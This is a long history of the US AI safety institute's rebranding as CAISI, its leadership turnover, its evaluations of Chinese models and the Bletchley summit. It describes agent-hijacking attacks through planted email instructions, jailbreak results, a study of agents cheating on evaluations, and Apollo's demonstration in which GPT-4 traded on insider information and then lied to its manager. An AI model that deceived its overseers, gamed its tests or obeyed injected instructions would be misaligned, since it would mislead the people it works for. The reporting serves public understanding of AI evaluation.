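Raimondo had named seven leaders by April 2024. Kelly went to Anthropic, and Rob Reich returned to Stanford from leave. The later careers of the other five are harder to establish, and it is unconfirmed whether or when Paul Christiano left.

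That uncertainty matters most for Christiano, because he was the only one of the seven from the AI safety community. He had been in the job for about ten months when the dismissals were threatened, so he was probably still on probation, unless his terms of appointment were unusual. He may have helped design the centre's first tests of Chinese models if he stayed through the summer, but not if he left in the spring.

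### New terms for research partners

In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the scientists in the institute's consortium, whose members had signed research agreements with NIST. According to EMEA Tribune's repost of the article, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them instead to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

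NIST also stopped developing tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, which could help counter deepfakes and misinformation. The American programme still covered bias, which the British one dropped, but NIST replaced concern about unfair treatment of groups with concern about political slant.

The change probably had less effect than the wording suggests. The agreement covered what outside partners would contribute and did not set the tests that the institute's own staff ran. FedScoop reported in 2026 that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing. Membership rose from about 200 at the launch to about 280, so members did not leave in large numbers. In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now concentrate on AI innovation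 and adoption.

### Lutnick's announcement

At the end of May 2025, Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. On 3 June, Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the Axios report was right, officials were still willing to keep the word "safety" shortly before the announcement.

Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure.

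The complaint does not describe the institute well, since it had no power to regulate anyone and its published tests did not cover political speech. Lutnick may have meant Biden's AI policy in general, or feared that voluntary standards would become law. The next day, Paulo Carvao of Harvard's Kennedy School called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick wanted the centre to uphold national security standards without using them to limit innovators (Carvao, 2025).

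### The old and new missions compared

The table compares the centre's functions in Lutnick's announcement with what the institute did in 2024. The description of the earlier company agreements comes from NIST.

| Function | Institute in 2024 | Centre from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company agreements | Voluntary; research on "capabilities and safety risks" and how to reduce them | Voluntary; research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
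| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hacking, biology, software and AI development, and safeguards | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Guidance | Preventing misuse of models, including for chemical, biological and cyber attacks | Security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Foreign models | None among its published tests | Abilities, adoption, possible backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
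| Other federal agencies | Chaired a taskforce on national security testing | Much the same coordination |
| Foreign governments | Joint tests with Britain; cooperation with other safety bodies | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad; US "dominance" of AI standards |

The agreements with companies and the tests of whether AI models can help with hacking or weapons changed least. The centre could continue most of the institute's work in those areas.

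The word "demonstrable" was a significant addition because a tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code by running the code, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a future system will escape human control. Concern about that risk is what most distinguishes the AI safety community from other people who test software. The words "such as" left the centre free to study loss of control, but the Commerce Department did not mention it. The department's list included "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems, although an American model could also hide what it was doing.

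The centre's mission no longer includes safety or trustworthiness, and the word "safety" appears in none of its six functions. In February 2024, Elham Tabassi had said that the agency was creating "the science, practice, and policy of AI safety and trustworthiness" (NIST, 2024).

Under its new mission, the centre had to argue against foreign rules that it considered burdensome, on behalf of an industry for which it was also the government's main point of contact. This function was the furthest from the institute's old role. Testers need to report a danger even when the finding might encourage a government to regulate. The centre could do both jobs honestly, but a foreign official would have good reason to ask which one had shaped its advice.

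### Tasks from the AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions. In March 2026, NIST told its advisory committee that over 25 of them named the agency (NIST, 2026). Some asked NIST to do work the institute might have done under Biden, such as developing the science of measuring AI models, keeping its national security tests up to date, and publishing guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations.

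Other tasks in the plan reflected the new administration's politics. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide whose development Tabassi had led. It also called for evaluations of advanced Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. A third group concerned economic growth and included measuring how much AI raises productivity in fields like healthcare and agriculture.

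By March 2026 the centre had drafted its guidelines for automated evaluations, and NIST was planning a workshop on the security of AI data centres. The revised framework was still to come. NIST had also returned to deepfakes, with a narrower focus. It was preparing a benchmark for the tools that forensic examiners use to detect them, a year after it dropped the labelling of synthetic content from its partners' agreements.

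Some of the centre's work overlapped with AI safety research. It published a study of how AI agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores, a small-scale version of a problem that worries alignment researchers. It asked the public how to secure AI agents and received about 400 submissions. Its partners included RAND and METR, which had grown out of Christiano's research centre. According to NIST, it also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, to help evaluate AI before agencies buy it.

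### The first evaluation of DeepSeek

The centre's best-known work under its new name was a series of reports on Chinese models. For the first, published on 30 September 2025, staff compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

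The most useful test for businesses measured agent hijacking. For example, an AI agent asked to summarise someone's email is hijacked if it obeys a message telling it to send the owner's password to a stranger. In a simulated office, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on advanced American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware. The institute had published its first experiments of this kind in January 2025, before it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

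The centre found that GPT-5-mini was on average 35% cheaper than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. MeriTalk reported this as DeepSeek costing 35% more, but the correct figure is about 54% (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

### Criticism of the framing

Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre was more cautious. MeriTalk quoted its warnings that the report did not claim that any model was generally superior and that its measurements had "methodological limitations". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the label "adversary AI".

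Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models that anyone can download, attacked the centre's evaluation of DeepSeek as "a political hit piece disguised as science". His main complaint in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is that the centre blurred two ways of using a model. Using DeepSeek's own app sends data to China, but downloading the model and running it on your own computer does not. Hartford also found no evidence in the report of backdoors or stolen data.

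He was right about the difference, and NIST's announcement would have been better if it had explained it. But running a model at home does not protect against hijacking, because the malicious instruction arrives in an email or document from somebody else. A user could watch the network, as Hartford suggested, see no traffic to China, and still have an agent that sends a password to a criminal.

Hartford also objected that the centre had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The comparison did include gpt-oss, but the objection has some force because that was the only one. Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates" was a poor summary for open models, though a fair one for closed models. In figures the centre published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8% of tasks on a software engineering benchmark and gpt-oss solved 42.6%, though gpt-oss did better at hacking.

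His complaint about political bias is harder to answer. The centre measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives but ran no matching test for American ones, because its instructions in the Action Plan covered only the Communist Party. The measurements may well be accurate, but they cannot show whether DeepSeek is more politically biased overall than its American rivals.

### Later evaluations

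| Model and developer | Published | Ability compared with US models | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | Heavy censorship in Chinese; relatively little in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks |
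| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier | Good resistance to hijacking; weaker biology safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Well behind the best US models at hacking | Safeguards did not stop it trying to develop attacks |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, so an English-speaking user might hardly notice the censorship. The centre also tracked the model's use and found that it had only a tenth as many downloads from the main model-sharing website in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month.

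The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using item response theory, a statistical technique from exam marking. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as θ−δ increases. The centre estimates all the scores together from a large table of which models solved which tasks.

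NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) rates models' ability on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times better odds of success on a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

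DeepSeek's own tests had put the model level with American ones only two months old. The centre attributed the difference between its results and DeepSeek's partly to its use of unpublished tasks. On one public maths benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Hartford had criticised the centre's private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce them. That is a real limitation, but companies can train their models for public tests. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which reduced the risk of a biased selection.

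The centre's single score gave equal weight to five subjects, so it hides differences such as a model being excellent at maths but mediocre at hacking. The gap also depends on which subjects are included. DeepSeek's model scored only 46% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 79% for GPT-5.5, and the centre's results for GLM-5.2 did not include that test. The omission may partly explain why China's lag appeared to narrow from eight months to six.

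NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was the most balanced of the reports. The centre tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on the model, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when staff gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Staff added that these results understated the danger, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

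The British institute helped assess Kimi K3 the same month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. On one hacking benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this report and 21% in the centre's own report two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

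None of NIST's reports on the two Kimi models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 included a statement from Lutnick. The three from 2026 also gave no results for Communist Party narratives, although the Action Plan had asked for such tests. Some of their findings did not fit a claim of American dominance. For example, DeepSeek's price disadvantage of 2025 had mostly reversed by May 2026, when V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

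### Whether the purpose changed

FedScoop thought the centre's main role had hardly changed, and listed AI governance and the use of federal land for data centres among other Biden policies that had survived the change of president. The centre's later work supports this view on testing. It kept the hijacking method, the national security taskforce and the agreements with companies, and it ran its agent tests on Inspect, the British institute's free software.

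Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a larger change, with more attention to AI's commercial potential alongside the evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities. Carvao similarly thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". The best evidence for this view is NIST's own presentation of March 2026, which listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The first three belong to trade and industrial policy, though a safety institute might have included the last two.

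The purpose therefore changed more than the testing did. In 2024 the institute tested American models mainly to see whether they were dangerous. From 2025 the centre also tested Chinese models to see how far behind they were, and officials could use the results to sell American ones. Both kinds of test require skill in getting past a model's safeguards or measuring its hacking ability, so safety researchers were still useful. But a researcher who had joined out of concern about loss of control had less reason to stay than a colleague in London, where the British institute kept that risk as a heading in its research agenda.

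## Who led and supervised the US centre in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had three heads in 2026. Collin Burns, an alignment researcher, lost the job in April within days of getting it. Chris Fall, a science administrator, resigned after three months. In July, Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Meanwhile, White House officials took a larger part in running the centre and told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

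### Collin Burns

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. At OpenAI he was the lead author of a 2023 paper on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems existed, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 usually performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did better than the weak model, but not nearly as well as it could have done if trained on correct answers.

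This work makes Burns a recruit from the AI safety community. Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, did not have that background, and neither did Ollie Ilott or Adam Beaumont in London. Burns's appointment would have given a safety researcher authority over the centre's staff and budget as well as its science.

The difficulty was that his last employer was Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security".

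The Daily Signal, a conservative news website, published the first account on 23 April, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It reported that the Commerce Department had picked Burns and then chosen Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. The *Washington Post* gave a different account the next day, which MeriTalk summarised.

| Account | What happened | Who decided | Reason given |
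|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | Burns had to resign as director | The White House | It realised that he had worked for Anthropic |
| Daily Signal | Burns was still joining when the department selected Fall | The Commerce Department | None, though the article described the quarrel with Anthropic |
| Commerce Department | It thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and moved in a different direction | The Commerce Department | Fall brought "the scientific leadership needed" |

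Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. The Daily Signal originally reported that he would leave the centre, then corrected the story. Later accounts treat him as having started, and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Burns was removed four days into his tenure (Khanna, 2026). The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a new employee can spend the first few days on paperwork.

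The accounts differ more about who made the decision and why. The department's statement did not mention Anthropic or explain what was wrong with its first choice. In July a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. That is hard to reconcile with the April statement, because a department that replaces one candidate with a better one does not usually expect the better one to leave soon. A White House objection, followed by a hurried search for a replacement, would explain both statements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that the White House had removed Burns, but attributed this only partly to the White House's hostility to Anthropic.

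If the *Post* was right, the White House learned late about Burns's Anthropic job, which he listed on his LinkedIn profile. Commerce officials therefore presumably knew about it and either thought it didn't matter or failed to check with the White House. The government was also still using Anthropic's products. Mitchell noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had then made available to only about 40 organisations.

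The episode probably made recruitment harder. Anthropic employs many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and any who considered a senior government job could now expect their employer to count against them. But the administration did not remove everyone with a connection to the company. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee whose appointment had caused a dispute at NIST in 2024, was still the centre's head of AI safety. He had therefore kept his job through the threatened dismissals of 2025 and the centre's first evaluations of Chinese models.

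### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall came from MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government, where he had been vice president for applied sciences for nearly four years. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term. Earlier, he held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked on defence programmes at the White House science office. He knew federal science and national security well, but he had not worked on severe risks from AI and does not count as a safety recruit.

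Fall dealt with technical matters while more senior officials argued over policy. When the administration restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June, he held technical meetings with the company and government officials. Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described several others competing for influence over AI that month, including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who had clashed with each other.

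Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 20 July that Fall had resigned, and the Commerce Department confirmed it the same day. The department's only explanation was that the job had been temporary. Khanna's letter referred to press reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Burns. The evidence for this is much weaker for Fall than for Burns, since the other reports of Fall's departure say he resigned.

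Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been NIST's director for three weeks when he also became acting director of the centre. He had to run an agency of more than 3,000 people while supervising tests of frontier models. The day after Fall's resignation became public, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

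The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks" and said Raman was already reviewing candidates. Almost four months later, on 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that the centre still had no permanent leader and Raman was still doing both jobs.

### Hiring and staff

The centre continued to look for researchers during these changes. On 19 December 2025 NIST invited AI experts to express interest in working there, and trade publications were still relaying the call in March 2026. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) listed three ways to take part: a federal job, a guest researcher position, or work through a non-profit. The British taskforce had recruited in much the same way in 2023, including through an online form.

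The centre wanted software engineers, AI researchers, structural biologists, and specialists in hacking and biosecurity for its offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. It also wanted people who could check whether a test measures what it is supposed to. The recruits would work on 17 tasks from Trump's AI Action Plan, including testing models' safeguards, monitoring foreign AI and detecting its political bias. The list of possible projects included nothing on alignment or loss of control.

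NIST's staff page *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), created in June, lists her as a research scientist on the centre's Applied Systems team. Her earlier research was on the statistics of scoring exams, which is useful to a centre that had begun to rate AI models with methods from exam marking but does not make her a safety recruit.

The centre has not published a headcount, but Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. The British institute had just over 100 technical staff in June, so the American centre may have had about 30, if Transformer was comparing the same kinds of employee. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had "experienced departures", but did not say who or how many had left. Losing three or four senior testers from a centre that small could leave nobody to run a whole area of work.

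Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said that people who could test models would easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase some British staff also use for their own time in government. Besides its $10 million from Congress, the centre had a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The loan could pay for computers or temporary staff, but was less suited to funding long-term jobs.

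### The halt in publication

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and named Cairncross as one of the officials. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order Trump had signed a week earlier.

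The order asked companies to give the government voluntary access to frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release, and called for a classified process for measuring how good the models were at hacking. Trump gave that task to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. He did not assign it to the centre, which had been testing models' hacking ability since 2024. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that a new group would do work the centre already did.

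An agency can leave out dangerous details and still publish a model's general level of ability, as the centre had mostly done. There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed report on how an unreleased model breaks into computers might help criminals or foreign governments, and the British institute withheld its biology findings in 2024 for a similar reason. The NSA is used to judging what an adversary could learn from a document.

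On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking the administration to let the centre publish as much as possible (Budd 2026). He argued that the centre's open findings helped outside researchers build on its work, and that its reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential, and wanted the NSA and the centre to work together.

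Despite the pause, the centre's reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Officials may have meant to stop only reports on American models, or may have made exceptions. A report on a Chinese company's weaknesses carried less political risk for the administration than one on an American company's.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained on 13 August that the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. He asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain by 1 September the removal of the two directors, the block on publication, and the centre's removal of documentation of its testing agreements with AI companies. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department had taken the section on the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website in May without explanation.

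The Associated Press reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finalised the government's new voluntary testing framework by early August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework so that people could at least see what the government was asking of companies.

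The halt may also have hurt recruitment. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and the centre could not make up for lost publications with higher pay.

### The new name and the Super Intelligence Force

The centre is now called CAISSI because Executive Order 14434, issued in September, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, the order covers official communications, websites and documents not required by statute, but agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

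The change was mainly in vocabulary. In October, the Marine Corps told its personnel to use the new term, "super intelligence", but said that it covered the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stayed the same. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes both this guidance and the Pentagon's renaming of its own AI office in November, which also left existing programmes in place.

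Who supervised the centre mattered more. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumer groups and others. Clayton had been a federal prosecutor and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that he regarded AI as a national security issue and opposed a pause in its development. Trump's announcement also named the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael. It named no one from the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, and no one who had worked in AI safety research.

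### The move towards the White House

Eight days later The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Reuters summary carried by CNA said neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could be reached immediately for comment. The story did not name the three officials, so it is unclear whether Christiano was one of them.

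A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House's role dates from about April, when Burns lost his job, and Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he told it to stop publishing. A White House official gave a more practical reason for the move, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

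In November, the Associated Press described informal reporting to a White House office, which may have been the same arrangement. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and did not identify the office. It also called the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, which overstates the centre's position. The centre's staff already answered through NIST to a member of Trump's cabinet.

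Even so, reporting to the White House is different from reporting to NIST. NIST's scientists don't have to run for election, and companies cooperate with them partly because NIST is known for neutral measurement. An informal arrangement is also hard for outsiders to examine, because there may be no published order specifying who can change a report or stop a test.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects from hacking to biological weapons, and might soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public interest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter so that officials could act at their discretion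 and in secret. He worried that this would push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others replied that working close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Some evidence supported them. The centre had been easy to ignore at NIST, and when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, it did not list the centre among the agencies developing the project, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. In Britain, reporting directly to the prime minister had helped the taskforce get started in 2023, and the institute still published results that embarrassed AI companies.

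So far the American evidence fits the critics' view better. By November, White House officials had halted the centre's publications and reportedly removed a qualified director because of his last employer. Congress was still allocating the centre $10 million a year. None of this proves that anyone altered a finding, but if the White House did soften a report that stayed secret, the public would have no way to find out.

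Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing was still for when the administration was encouraging companies to review their own models and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that the government can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a private firm lacks. But such testing gives the public little reassurance if the results stay classified too.

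### Bills to make the centre permanent

Members of Congress proposed several ways to give the centre a legal basis.

| Bill | Main provisions for the centre | Progress by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032; renames it the Center for AI Security and Innovation; orders a study of moving it out of NIST | House Science Committee approved it unanimously |
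| Great American AI Act (House) | Authorises $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029; moves it out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department; has it license private auditors of AI models | Discussion draft |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (Senate) | Establishes it within NIST; extends NIST's special authority to hire technical experts to 2035 | Introduced |

Jay Obernolte introduced the first of these bills on 18 June with three other Republicans and a Democrat, Valerie Foushee (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). He thought $20 million was far too little for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million when the committee met a week later, but withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, also wanted more than $20 million. Transformer reported that a House rule stopped the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that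 controls federal spending. These bills would also only authorise the money, and Congress would have to pass a separate spending bill before the centre received any of it.

Roll Call reported that Obernolte also tried to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew that amendment too, saying nobody yet knew the right number. The limit could matter as much as the budget, because the centre has to compete with AI companies for staff. The Senate bill would help with hiring by letting NIST keep its faster procedure for longer. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes most of that bill's activities as voluntary.

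The broader House draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed that, which made the draft harder to pass. Transformer reported that some people in the talks wanted to move the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business could conflict with testing AI for danger. The Energy Department has supercomputers and scientists who work on nuclear weapons, but a move there would probably make the centre's work more secret.

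A law would make it much harder for a president to close the centre, and permanence might help it recruit. But nobody tried to close it in 2026. Unless Congress included rules on appointing the director and publishing results, the White House could still remove a director, as with Burns, or stop a report.

The House Science Committee accepted an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that would have the centre assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Lutnick had left that subject out of the centre's functions in 2025. Many safety researchers would welcome the change.

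## What effect the recruits had on government and company decisions

A researcher can hold a government post for years without changing anything. Crediting the recruits with influence requires evidence that they held a post, that they learned something outsiders didn't know, that someone in charge listened to them, and that this person then made a different decision. It is easy to prove that someone held a post but much harder to prove that they changed a decision, because nobody can observe what the prime minister would have done in 2023 with a different taskforce chair.

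Collin Burns held a post at the US centre for a few days at most, and probably advised nobody. In 2024 the institutes found that people could usually get past the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model. There is no public sign that those findings changed the model or delayed its release.

### The Bletchley Park summit

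Rishi Sunak announced the AI safety summit on 7 June 2023, eleven days before the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair, so the taskforce did not persuade him to hold it. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the Malaysian newspaper The Star traced the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast their systems were improving. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that reviews former ministers' new jobs called Sunak the summit's "driving force".

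The taskforce had more influence over what ministers saw when they arrived on 1 November. It prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, the four subjects delegates discussed in the first round of meetings.

Apollo Research, one of the taskforce's partners, built the demonstration that got the most attention. It set up GPT-4 as a trading agent for an imaginary investment firm and told it the firm was in financial trouble. The agent then received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that using such information was illegal, but in repeated trials it often bought the shares anyway. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand, it said no.

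The firm and its money were imaginary, and the researchers designed the pressure on the agent. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the BBC that his team had to search for situations that produced this behaviour, which he found slightly reassuring. Even so, any minister who thought deceptive AI was science fiction could now watch an existing model lie about a crime.

In November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or by failing to follow human intentions. They agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies. The declaration imposed no duties on companies and had no means of enforcement, but it covered alignment, which had been the concern of a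 few hundred specialists at the start of the year.

It is hard to say how much of that text came from the taskforce, because no public record shows who proposed which sentence. The government published the declaration on the first day, so diplomats must have settled the wording before ministers watched the demonstrations. But Hogarth and his advisers may have influenced earlier drafts.

The safety community's influence is easier to see in the decisions made around the summit. Sunak turned the taskforce into a lasting institute, and governments chose Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board, to lead an international report on the science. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and several did. One practice it asked about was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which dangerous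 abilities would require stronger safeguards. ARC Evals, another of the taskforce's partners, had been promoting the idea. Anthropic had already published such a policy in September, so the government can be credited only with speeding up a practice that had begun without it.

### The dispute over the summit's agenda

Before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. They objected that large technology companies dominated the event and that the agenda favoured speculative, distant dangers. People could already lose a job or be refused a loan because of an algorithm, and those most exposed to such harms had little part in the meeting. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, made a similar argument in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether losing health cover because of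 a faulty algorithm was not existential for an older man.

The organisers replied that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses. They said they had chosen frontier AI because its risks cross borders and no other international forum was dealing with them properly, while other bodies were already working on the more familiar harms. One of the four opening sessions was about AI's effects on society, and the guests included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both of which study present harms. The declaration also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias.

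A two-day meeting cannot cover everything, so this was a reasonable answer, but only if the government gave the other harms enough attention elsewhere. Fifteen months later, ministers dropped bias from the institute's remit and again said that other officials were dealing with it. The critics were right that a narrow agenda could become a lasting priority.

### Safeguards that companies repaired

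Two statements from September 2025 are the clearest evidence that the institutes' tests changed a product. OpenAI reported that testers at the US centre had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

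The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways to get around its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses directly and used other reports to train its classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers.

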